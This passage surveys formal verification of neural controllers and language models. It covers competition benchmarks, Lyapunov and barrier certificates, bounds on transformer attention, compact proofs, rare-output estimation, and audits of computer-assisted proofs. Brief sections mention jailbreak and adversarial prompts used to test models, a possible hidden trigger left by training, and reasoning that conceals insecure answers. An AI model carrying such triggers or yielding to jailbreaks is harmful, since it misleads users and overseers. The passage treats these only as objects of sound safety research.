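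Reachability tools for neural controllers grew directly out of rigorous equation solvers. Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino introduced Taylor models with interval remainders, which the solver Flow* uses to enclose the solutions of differential equations. CROWN-Reach uses Flow* for the physical system, called the plant, and CROWN for the network, then combines the Taylor models with CROWN's linear bounds. JuliaReach uses its own Taylor-model solver for the plant and zonotopes for the network. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for the network.

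### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly "friendly competition" for programs that verify systems with continuous motion. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its eighth round for neural controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The table gives the results for CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach. A dash means the report doesn't state the network's size.

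| System | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Time (control cycles) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s (50) | Proved by all three |
| Cart with a rotating weight, three controllers | 4 | 3 × 20 for two of them | 20 s (20) or 5 s (10) | Proved by all three |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s (50) | Proved by all three |
| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the last advice | nine networks, 5 × 20 | 10 s (10) | Partly proved, partly refuted |
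| Single pendulum | 2 | – | 1 s (20) | Proved by all three |
| Double pendulum, two controllers | 4 | – | 1 s or 0.4 s (20) | One proved by two tools, the other refuted by all three |
| Airplane | 12 | – | 2 s (20) | Refuted by all three |
| Rotation of a rigid body | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s (30) | Proved by all three |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s (50) | Proved by CORA and CROWN-Reach |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s (40) | Open |
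| Robot avoiding an obstacle, two controllers | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s (30) | One proved by all three, the other by CORA and CROWN-Reach |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | – | 10 s (500) | Proved by CORA for a smaller starting set |

The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so it analyzes slightly different systems and can reach a different answer. The other three tools proved that the single pendulum swings into its target range in time, but immrax found that it doesn't when the same network reacts continuously.

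The quadrotor has 12 state variables, four times as many as the Lorenz equations, but only six are uncertain at the start and the proof covers only five seconds. Tucker's proof had to cover a whole attractor for all future time. Even so, CROWN-Reach had to split the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. CORA took 33 seconds. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking each uncertain range to a hundredth of its width.

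For the robot that avoids an obstacle, the training method greatly affected how long verification took. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states.

The pole on a cart is hard to verify because the computer reads the state every 0.02 seconds, so errors in the bounds can compound over 500 readings. CORA reduced each starting range to 40% of its width, leaving less than 3% of the original four-dimensional volume.

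In the docking benchmark, the spacecraft's speed limit rises with its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to this nonlinear specification, but the margin for overestimation is also very small. At one corner of the starting set, the speed is 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of starting velocities.

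The tools settled essentially the same questions as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them. No controller has more than a thousand neurons, so all are far smaller than many networks that researchers have verified without a physical system attached.

### A car that follows another

In the cruise-control benchmark, the leading car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead. It travels at 32 to 32.2 metres per second and suddenly brakes at about 2 metres per second squared. The following car starts at 30 to 30.2 metres per second, and every tenth of a second a network chooses its acceleration. The specification requires the gap in metres to stay at or above

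10 + 1.4 × (speed of the following car)

for five seconds. At the start, this is about 52 metres. All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds.

The proof is correct but shows little about the controller. The leading car is faster at first and takes time to slow down. The benchmark's equations imply that a following car that ignored the braking and kept its speed would be about 67 metres behind after five seconds, and would break the rule only after more than six. The specification therefore rules out a controller that accelerates hard, but not one that ignores the braking.

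### Two aircraft at different heights

VerticalCAS is a relative of ACAS Xu that advises a pilot to climb or descend. It has nine networks, one for each piece of advice it might have given a second earlier. The advice with the highest score determines which network runs next, so a verifier has to establish which advice that is as well as follow the motion of the aircraft.

The pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The specification requires the height difference to stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds, whichever permitted accelerations the pilot chooses. Three choices a second give up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. The tools checked only the cases where the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration or always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

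| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle choice | Choice that brings them closer |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Refuted |
| 25.5 | Refuted | Refuted |
| 28.5 | Refuted | Refuted |

The specification must hold for every sequence, so a single bad sequence is enough to make it false for each of the three faster descents. It remains open for the slowest descent because the tools didn't check sequences that mix the choices.

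A short calculation suggests why the results change between 19.5 and 25.5. Suppose the network immediately tells the pilot to stop descending. The pilot then accelerates upwards at a rate a between 8.05 and 10.73 feet per second squared. If d is the initial rate of descent, the difference in height after k seconds is

s(k) = s(0) − dk + ½ak².

For s(0) = 129 and d = 22.5, the slowest response gives 97.7 feet after three seconds, but the middle response never gives less than 102.8 feet. For d = 28.5, even the fastest response gives at most 97.5 feet after two seconds, wherever the aircraft starts in its range. No advice could have met the specification in that case, so the refutation isn't evidence that the network was badly trained.

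A violation of the benchmark's specification isn't a near collision either. The benchmark defines a near collision as less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally, but the specification tests only the vertical distance. The aircraft start 25 seconds away from losing their horizontal separation, so they are still 15 seconds from losing it when the test ends.

### Lyapunov functions

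Reachability proofs cover a fixed length of time, at most 40 seconds in the competition. A proof that uses a Lyapunov function can cover all future time without following any trajectories. A Lyapunov function is a function V of the state that is zero at a rest point, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves, so the state has to approach the rest point.

The Lorenz equations give a simple example if we replace the parameter 28 with ½. Take

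V = x²/10 + y² + z².

Substituting the equations gives its rate of change:

dV/dt = 3xy − 2x² − 2y² − (16/3)z².

Since 3xy is never more than 1.5x² + 1.5y², this rate is negative everywhere except at the origin. Every trajectory therefore converges to the origin, and the attractor has disappeared. The proof needs only one inequality about points in space.

A suitable V is usually hard to guess for a system with a neural controller, so researchers train a second network to be V. A verifier checks the conditions over a region and returns any counterexamples, which the researchers add to the training data before training and checking again.

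Verifiers usually work on boxes, but a decrease throughout a box is not enough. A trajectory might leave through the side of the box, and nothing is known about V outside. The remedy in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* is to use the part of the box where V is below some number c. For a system that moves in steps from x to g(x), the verifier checks that every x in the box satisfies

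V(x) ≥ c, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) lies in the box,

where κ is a small positive number. A state with V below c then moves to another such state in the box, with a smaller V, and so on for ever. States with V ≥ c are exempt, so the corners of the box, where the conditions may fail, don't have to spoil the proof.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent results. It uses a ReLU network for V and divides the box into the regions where V is linear. The slope of V is constant on each region, so only the motion of the system still has to be bounded. The table gives the time for the whole process, including training, and the time for verifying a finished V.

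| System | State variables | Neural controller | Whole process | Verification alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 12 neurons | 11 s | 6.5 s |
| Lorenz equations with ½ in place of 28 | 3 | None | 43 s | 12 s |
| Robot arm with two joints | 4 | 256 neurons | 3,194 s | 143 s |
| Epidemic in ten linked populations | 10 | None | 77 s | about 3 s |

When Yarbrough and colleagues gave the robot arm and the ten-variable epidemic to α,β-CROWN and vibecheck as single problems, neither tool finished within an hour. The number of dimensions doesn't determine the difficulty by itself. The epidemic's V had only 107 linear regions, while the V for the Lorenz equations had 10,868. The problem is co-NP-complete in the worst case, which makes it as hard as proving a logic puzzle has no solution.

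The checks leave out a cube around the rest point, extending 10⁻⁶ in each direction, where the decrease becomes too small to verify. Also, a V that decreases throughout the box guarantees convergence from a starting state only if all states with the same or a smaller V lie inside the box, so the guaranteed region may be smaller than the box.

### Barrier functions

A Lyapunov function shows that a system comes to rest, but a car in traffic mainly has to avoid hitting things. A barrier function h is zero or positive on a set of safe states and negative outside it. The condition to verify is that, wherever h is zero or positive,

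dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive number α. At the edge of the set, h is zero, so h can't decrease there and the system can't cross.

The obvious choice of h often fails. For the two cars, that choice is the actual gap minus the required gap. If the following car is exactly at the required gap, closing quickly and not yet braking, h is zero and about to become negative. A working barrier function has to exclude that state even though the car has not yet broken any rule. The difficult part is finding a function that excludes enough states but not too many.

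Neural barrier functions have so far worked mainly on small problems. In *Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* (2026), verifying a neural barrier function for a flexible robot arm took 5.35 seconds, compared with 9.47 seconds for a polynomial one. The network had 153 parameters, but training determined only four independent quantities. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains on whole sets of states, so successful training proves that the certificate is valid. Training its simplest network always succeeded for a linear system with four variables, but never within 10,000 rounds for a system with more complicated equations.

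### When the simulation is not the system

Some proofs about controllers concern a simulation of the plant, which advances in steps, instead of the differential equation. Rychlik's simulation with a step of 0.1, which cycles forever among four points, shows how far apart the two can be. His equations are

dx/dt = −2x − x²/(1 + y⁴)

dy/dt = −30y − y²/(1 + x⁴).

From the starting point (1, 1), both variables stay positive and decrease, x at least as fast as e^(−2t) and y at least as fast as e^(−30t). The true solution therefore converges to zero.

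Near zero, a step of length s in Heun's method multiplies y by

1 − 30s + (30s)²/2.

At s = 0.1 this factor is 2.5, so zero repels the simulated solution. At s = 0.05 it is 0.625, and zero attracts it again. The change happens at s = 1/15. When x is zero, a step of 0.1 takes y to

g(y) = 2.5y − 0.1y² − 0.02y³ − 0.0005y⁴,

and y cycles through about 4.61, 7.21, 3.97 and 6.97. Multiplying the slopes of g at these points gives about 0.46. Because this is below 1, and x also shrinks at every step, the cycle attracts nearby points. If the number 30 is made larger at the same step length, the simulation goes through cycles of 8, 16 and more points and eventually becomes chaotic.

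This calculation is better evidence for the cycle than the interval program that Rychlik prints. The program reports that four regions around the points of the cycle are invariant, meaning that no simulated solution leaves them. But one of these regions contains the point (0, 8.4), and a single step moves that point to about (0, −0.4), which is outside all four.

Here the simulation makes a stable system look unstable. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. The solutions of dy/dt = 30y grow about twentyfold every 0.1 units of time. The backward Euler method, another textbook scheme, computes the next value y′ by solving y′ = y + 0.1 × 30y′, which gives y′ = −y/2. The simulated solution therefore shrinks to zero, and a proof about the simulation would lead to the false conclusion that the system is stable.

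Xie and Alanwar also certify a simulation, though with a more accurate scheme, and they explain how to extend their certificates to the differential equation. At each step, a program would have to enclose the difference between the scheme and the true solution, add it to the reachable set, and enclose the states between steps. Rigorous equation solvers already do all of this. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use such solvers for the plant, so most of their competition proofs apply to the differential equation itself.

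## Can anything be proved about a language model?

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token. To write an answer, a program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Researchers have proved properties of small language models, and of the short answers that larger models give to individual prompts. As of December 2026, nobody has published a proof that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) meets a safety requirement on all prompts.

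### What is different about text

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every possible input. There are even more possible images, but one interval calculation can cover every image whose brightness values fall within a given range. Tokens have no values between them, so they don't form ranges like this. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a verifier can put a box or a ball around that list. But most points in that region don't belong to any token, and a synonym may lie outside it.

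The layers are different too. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, attention layers let each token collect information from the others. For each token, the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. Apart from a scaling factor, a token with query q then receives

a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ, where aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ) / (exp(q·k₁) + … + exp(q·kₙ)).

If the input to an attention layer is uncertain, then so are q, k and v, and the layer multiplies uncertain quantities together twice, whereas a linear layer only multiplies them by fixed weights.

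It is also unclear what to prove. A classifier's answer is correct if one score exceeds the others, but nobody can write "this answer is harmless" as an inequality. Researchers therefore use an oracle, a program that labels each answer acceptable or unacceptable, and any proof is relative to those labels. In one experiment in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues asked a model for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. Their oracle counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three programs, so it would also have flagged a refusal that named one.

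### Bound propagation on text classifiers

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, developed the first robustness verifier for transformers. To bound a product qk, where q lies between q₁ and q₂ and k between k₁ and k₂, they use the fact that (q − q₁)(k₂ − k) can't be negative. Multiplying this out gives

qk ≤ k₂q + q₁k − q₁k₂,

which is linear in q and k, so a CROWN-style backward pass can use it.

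The product (q₂ − q)(k − k₁) gives a second bound of the same kind. If q and k lie in [−1, 1], the two bounds on qk are 1 + q − k and 1 − q + k. Either alone proves only that qk is at most 3, but their average is 1, the exact maximum. Plain intervals also give 1 here, but they lose the connection between the product and the input. Every weighted average of the two bounds is valid, so in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) choose the weights by gradient steps, as α-CROWN chooses its slopes.

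They tested this on ten classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative. Eight were transformers with one to six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model. In each of 1,400 tests, they looked for the farthest a single word's embedding could move without changing the answer. With one layer, the new method certified about the same distance as Shi and colleagues' method. With six layers, it certified up to 3.6 times the distance. Liu and colleagues still describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage". All of the models tested classify text rather than generate it.

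In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) studied GPT-2 small, a model that generates text, but only one of its 144 attention heads at a time. Ataei allowed every token vector that a head reads to change by a small fraction of its length. The main difficulty is the product of query and key, not the exponentials. When the query and key can both vary within boxes, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens.

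Ataei's own method bounds all of a head's products together. The table gives the typical overestimate as a share of how far the output can actually move.

| Change in each token | Plain intervals | CROWN | Ataei's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 720% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 910% | 19% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 1,530% | 64% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 1,920% | 217% | 9.8% |

Ataei's method takes about 22 seconds per head. CROWN takes about 0.01 to 0.02 seconds, but its bounds are looser because it bounds each operation separately. For example, if a point in the 768-dimensional embedding space of GPT-2 small is within distance 1 of the origin, the squares of its coordinates add up to at most 1. Bounding each square separately gives a total of 768, because any one of them can be as large as 1. For the nonlinear part of a whole GPT-2 block, Ataei calculated that bounding operations separately makes the bounds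 about 140 times too large in a typical case, and CROWN's measured bounds were somewhat looser than that. Certifying several blocks in a row remains an open problem.

Word substitutions are easier than continuous changes, at least for one head. Suppose that each of 20 words has ten permitted versions, which gives 10²⁰ sentences. We want to know whether the head's output in some direction can exceed a number t. Writing hⱼ for the value of word j in that direction and sⱼ for its score, the output exceeds t exactly when

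exp(s₁)(h₁ − t) + … + exp(sₙ)(hₙ − t) > 0.

Once we fix the word that supplies the query, every other word affects only its own term, so we can choose the best version of each word separately. Trying all ten queries takes about 2,000 evaluations for each t. This shortcut stops working after the first layer, because every token then depends on the whole sentence.

Training image classifiers to have small Lipschitz constants made them much easier to certify. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this method is poorly suited to language models. The constants are based on distances between embeddings, not between sentences. Many tasks also require attention to concentrate sharply on one token, which small constants prevent.

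### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of how a model works to prove lower bounds on its accuracy over all inputs, whereas a robustness proof covers the neighbourhood of one input. The researchers trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head and no ReLU layers, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of inputs.

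There are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a program can try them all. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy but takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10¹⁸ inputs.

To find shorter proofs, the team examined the weights and found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so if the two largest inputs are 20 and 21, they receive attention in a ratio of roughly 23 to 77.

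One shortcut needs only a little of this explanation. The model is right if a certain sum, with one term from each of the four positions, is negative for every wrong answer. If we ignore the small effect of order, the sum for the input (50, 20, 30, 10) is the average of the sums for (50, 20, 20, 10) and (50, 30, 30, 10). If the model gets both of these right, it also gets (50, 20, 30, 10) right. The program therefore only has to check inputs made of the largest number, the last number (which supplies the query) and one other, assuming the worst order each time. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 such combinations, and this limit stays the same for longer inputs.

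Even shorter proofs check only pairs of numbers. They put all numbers well below the largest into one group and assume the worst case for the group, which weakens the bound only a little because those numbers receive little attention. They also have to bound sums such as f(x, y) + g(y, z) without checking every triple. Adding the minimum of f to the minimum of g lets y take a different value in each term, which is the dependency problem again. If g depends mainly on y, the program can move the average of g over z into f, so that most of the influence of y is in one term. This doubled the accuracy that the team could prove by checking pairs.

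| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Check triples | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Check pairs, with cruder bounds on two parts of the model | 2 million | 28.3% |

Checking triples takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. Checking pairs instead reduces the number of operations by only another factor of 16 and loses 25 points. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. Among some proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for models that fitted the explanation better.

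This makes the method useful for testing explanations as well as models. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how a network's weights produce its behaviour, and its explanations are often informal. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to grade any such explanation with a proof. If the explanation leaves out something important, the bound will be poor or the proof will be long. The paper also cites later work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

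However, the models are tiny, and the task has an exact right answer for every input. Gross and colleagues also say their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the models.

### Why unexplained noise spoils the bounds

In these models, a 64-by-64 table determines how much attention each input number receives. The table consists almost entirely of one simple pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so replacing the table with it causes only a small error.

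But the model stores four matrices whose product is this table, not the table itself. Multiplying them is one of the steps to avoid if the proof is to be short. When the team simplified each matrix separately, the individual errors were small, but the bound on their combined effect was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the resulting bound on accuracy was useless.

A proof has to allow for the worst way in which the errors could combine. Suppose a calculation adds up 10,000 errors, each either 0.01 or −0.01. The worst total is 100. If the signs are unrelated, the total is typically about 1, and the chance that it exceeds 5 is less than one in a million. To use a bound much smaller than 100 in a proof, we would have to show that the errors mostly cancel, and the only way we know to do that may be to add up all 10,000.

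Gross and colleagues suspect that this problem is common. There may often be no short explanation of why the errors in a network's layers don't build up. In that case no short proof exists either, however well people understand the rest of the network. Their model had only one layer in which this could happen, while a large model has many.

### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, has proposed estimating quantities with heuristic arguments instead of bounding the worst case. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out this idea in 2022. A heuristic argument assumes that the parts of a quantity are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. For the 10,000 errors, it would give a total of around 1. That estimate would change if someone noticed that half of the errors always have the same sign.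 A valid proof never needs such a revision, so a heuristic argument can't replace one when a mistake would be very harmful.

ARC has tested related methods on rare outputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how likely a model is to produce a particular token when its prompts come from a given distribution. With n random prompts, we can measure probabilities down to about 1/n. Below that, we will usually see no cases, so we can't tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

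One approach, importance sampling, searches for prompts that produce the target token, then corrects the estimate for having sampled those prompts more often than they normally occur. Another uses the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes just before choosing a token. It splits each activation into the part that favours the target token and the rest, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 10,000 real activations into 100 million artificial ones, but it assumes that the two parts are independent.

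Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared these approaches on models with one, two and four layers, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling often found no suitable prompt for the rarest tokens and returned zero. The method that recombines activations tended to give estimates that were too high, because the parts are not independent. Parulekar and Liu also object that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them, since nobody would have those probabilities in practice.

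Their own method divides a rare event into steps that are each fairly likely. It starts with a population of activations, discards those furthest from producing the target token, and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the rest. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each round. If half survive in each of 30 rounds, the estimate is 2⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻⁹. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did better than the recombining one on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombining method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

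None of these methods gives a guaranteed bound on the error of its estimate. They assume that activations follow a simple distribution, which is least likely to be true in the cases that matter most. For example, if training had left a hidden trigger in a model, the activations it causes might look nothing like the ones used to fit the distribution. The tests also cover only single tokens, whereas a harmful answer is usually many tokens long.

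### Extracting an automaton

In October 2026, Agarwal and colleagues proposed replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, which computer scientists already know how to analyse. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states and a weight for each move between them. To find the weight of a string, we multiply the weights along each path that spells it and add up the products. Standard algorithms can compare two weighted automata or check some of their properties.

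The first step is to rewrite a one-layer attention model as a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory. This works because attention is a fraction, and the network can update what it needs to compute the numerator and denominator as it reads. The printed construction mistakenly divides by the total weight at the end, even though its running value is already the finished average. For a single token, attention should return v, but the printed network returns v/exp(q·k). Removing the last division fixes this. The network also needs the final token's query before it reads the first token, so a version that reads strictly from left to right would need a separate memory for every token that might come last.

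The second step builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the network's output for the two joined together. If the table has rank r, meaning that every row is a linear combination of the same r rows, an automaton with r states reproduces it exactly. If the table is only close to one of rank r, the automaton approximates it. Even with beginnings limited to two tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives the table about 2.5 billion rows.

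Finally, a statistical test compares samples from the model with the automaton. The test is supposed to accept every model closer to the automaton than a chosen distance and reject every one further away, but no finite sample can reliably separate distances just below the limit from distances just above it. The number of samples needed also grows exponentially with the length of the strings.

Agarwal and colleagues say that these requirements kept them from trying the method on a real transformer. Even if the method worked on one, a close match would not rule out rare failures. Their distance measure adds up the differences in probability over all strings, so a model at distance 0.01 from a perfectly safe automaton could still produce a harmful string 0.5% of the time.

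### Following the likely answers to one prompt

For a single prompt, we can bound the probability of an acceptable answer without analysing the network's layers. The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and one run of the model gives the exact probabilities of all the branches at one point. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applies branch and bound to this tree of outputs, instead of to inputs, and explores the most likely branches first. If the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 60% and the unacceptable ones 25%, the remaining 15% could be acceptable or unacceptable, so the probability of an acceptable answer must be between 60% and 75%.

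They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion weights, by far the largest in this section. Each task had 300 prompts, most of which combined a request with instructions designed to provoke bad answers. They called a prompt "safe" if at least 90% of the answers would be acceptable, "risky" if fewer would, and "open" if the bounds could not determine which.

| Model | Toxic language: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open |
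|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

The method is better at showing that a model is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. A prompt in the "safe" column may still produce an unacceptable answer one time in ten, which is far too often when the answer could be dangerous.

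The answers were also at most 32 tokens long. The program stopped exploring a branch once its probability fell below 0.001. If a model had two equally likely choices at every token, every branch would fall below that limit after ten tokens, so a longer answer would remain completely unresolved. The program also needs the model's exact probabilities, which only the developers can get for most frontier models.

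Wadhwa and colleagues applied the same method to two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Among the chains of reasoning that drafted secure code, 22% for one model and 49% for the other led to a final answer with more than a 10% chance of being insecure, a risk that reading the reasoning would not have revealed.

Nazeri and colleagues also search the tree, but only for harmful answers. In the Wi-Fi experiment, ordinary sampling of about 1,000 tokens from a model with 3 billion weights found no harmful answers. Their search proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 4 × 10⁻⁸ at one setting. A lower bound like this can show that a failure is possible, but not that failures are rare.

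### Certificates from samples

To show that failures are rare in a model of any size, we can test it on random prompts. If n independent tests produce no failures, the Clopper–Pearson formula, a standard result from 1934, gives an upper limit on the failure rate of

1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n,

with 95% confidence. Ten thousand clean tests put the rate below 0.037%. At that rate, a system that answers a billion prompts a day could still fail 370,000 times a day. Getting the limit down to one in a million takes 3.7 million clean tests.

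As with randomized smoothing, there is a small chance that the sample was misleading. The certificate also holds only for the distribution the prompts came from. A low average failure rate doesn't rule out a prompt on which the model fails every time, and an attacker may search for such a prompt rather than choose at random.

Wadhwa and colleagues partly address this by sampling from a distribution of attacks. For every model, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of their adversarial prompts about private email addresses were risky. For toxic language, the corresponding figures were at least 14% for Qwen3-4B and at least 83% for the three worst models. These certificates cover only the attacks in their collection, and a new kind of attack could succeed more often.

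Small samples can leave very wide bounds on how often a model responds safely. *Lumos* (2025) reports such bounds for two small models, using 50 sampled jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) for each request. For the first request, the bounds on one model's share of safe responses were 60% to 100% with jailbreaks and 21% to 100% without them. Both intervals include 100%, so the 21% figure doesn't show that the model was less safe without jailbreaks.

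Sampling is the only one of these approaches that gives an upper limit on a frontier model's failure rate today, because it requires only running the model. It is harder to use when the model works as an agent on a task with many steps. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that each step depends on what came before, so the steps are not independent tests. A thousand steps in one task may amount to a single sample. Whole tasks can be independent if we draw them separately, but collecting them is slow when each takes hours, and a new version of the model needs a new set.

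## Who checks the proof and the program that produced it?

A program can print the right number without having proved anything. Take the earlier proof that x(1 − x) stays below 0.35 on [0, 1], in which a program bounds the function on ten pieces and reports 0.3 as the largest upper bound. Four links have to hold:

1. From the claim to the formula: the ten pieces have to cover [0, 1], and a bound on each piece has to imply the claim.
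2. From the formula to the code: the program has to evaluate that function on those ten pieces.
3. From the code to the arithmetic: the machine has to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up.
4. From the output back to the claim: the printed number has to be the largest of the ten upper bounds, and it has to be below 0.35.

Suppose the program's loop stops one piece early and skips [0.9, 1]. The program still prints 0.3, because the largest bounds come from the middle pieces. The claim is still true, but the program hasn't proved it for the last piece. Running the program again on another machine would give the same number, so it wouldn't expose the error.

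### An audit of a published certificate

In *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, Zheng (2026) followed these links through a published proof about fluids. Elgindi and Pasqualotto set out to show that a linear operator describing small disturbances of an approximate Boussinesq profile is invertible apart from one direction. They need this fact in a companion paper on blow-up in the Boussinesq and Euler equations, though Chen and Hou's older proof doesn't use it. Their MATLAB programs work with exact fractions, so rounding errors can't affect the result.

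Zheng found 11 defects that affect the proof, as well as some harmless misprints. Zheng classifies six of the 11 as being only in the code, where a reader of the paper alone could not have seen them. The paper had passed peer review at *Communications in Mathematical Physics*, and the version published in October 2025 corrects none of them.

One defect concerns the infinite sum

a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + a₃c₃ + …

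Here the a's are coefficients of the profile, and the c's start at c₁ = 1 and follow the rule cₖ₊₁ = cₖ × (2k − 1)/(2k). The program adds up the first 500 terms and allows 0.0002 for the rest. To justify this allowance, it checks only the size of the coefficients at k = 500, although many small terms can have a large sum. The paper has a formula for such remainders, but in this case it requires a quantity that doesn't exist.

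Zheng calculated the next 11 terms exactly. In each of them, aₖ is more than 3/4000 and cₖ is more than 4/165, so together they exceed

11 × 3/4000 × 4/165 = 0.0002.

The first 11 omitted terms therefore use up the whole allowance, and infinitely many more follow, so the allowance and any later bound that relies on it are wrong.

Some of the other defects are ordinary slips. The paper numbers a list of coefficients from 0, but MATLAB numbers the entries of a list from 1. A line that reads entry 25 therefore gets coefficient 24 and multiplies it by the factor meant for coefficient 25. Elsewhere, a loop should check the sign of each number in a list and raise a warning if one is wrong. The programmer left out the index, so the loop compares the whole list with zero each time. MATLAB treats such a condition as true only if every entry satisfies it, which can't happen in a list that contains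 both signs, so the warning never appears. In the paper itself, a contribution that could be as large as 245/46, or about 5.3, goes into a total as 3.

Exact arithmetic secured only the third of the four links. These errors don't refute the theorem, and Zheng expects to publish a corrected and simpler proof. The correction will take more than changing a few lines, because each wrong number feeds into later bounds, and someone has to recompute all of them.

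Referees could easily miss such things because, as Zheng notes, they would need to master the mathematics, the numerical analysis, the programming language and the software tools all at once. Zheng used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to compare formulas with code and write test scripts, then checked each finding against the source and each numerical one by exact calculation. Reported errors are easy to confirm this way, but an audit that finds none is weaker evidence, since the auditor may have missed some.

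Earlier audits had similar results. In 1982 Schmidt checked part of the first proof of the four-colour theorem and found mishandled cases, some of which required changes to the argument. A later study of Lam's problem, a question in finite geometry, found inconsistent counts in the earlier computer searches but confirmed their conclusion.

### Twelve years for the Kepler conjecture

A more thorough remedy is to have a proof assistant check every step. The largest early example concerns the Kepler conjecture, which states that no packing of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%, the density of a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges. Samuel Ferguson and Thomas Hales proved the conjecture in 1998 with a long mathematical text and, according to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009), three major pieces of computer code. The full proof didn't appear in print until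 2006.

In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) describes the finished work. A computer can check the main formal statement in about five hours. That statement reduces the conjecture to three claims that need heavy computation, which the team also had to verify formally.

The finished proof of the Kepler conjecture combines two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle, so the trusted base includes both of them and the way their results fit together. It also includes a person's judgment that the formal statement expresses what Kepler meant, because a proof assistant can confirm only that the statement follows from the axioms.

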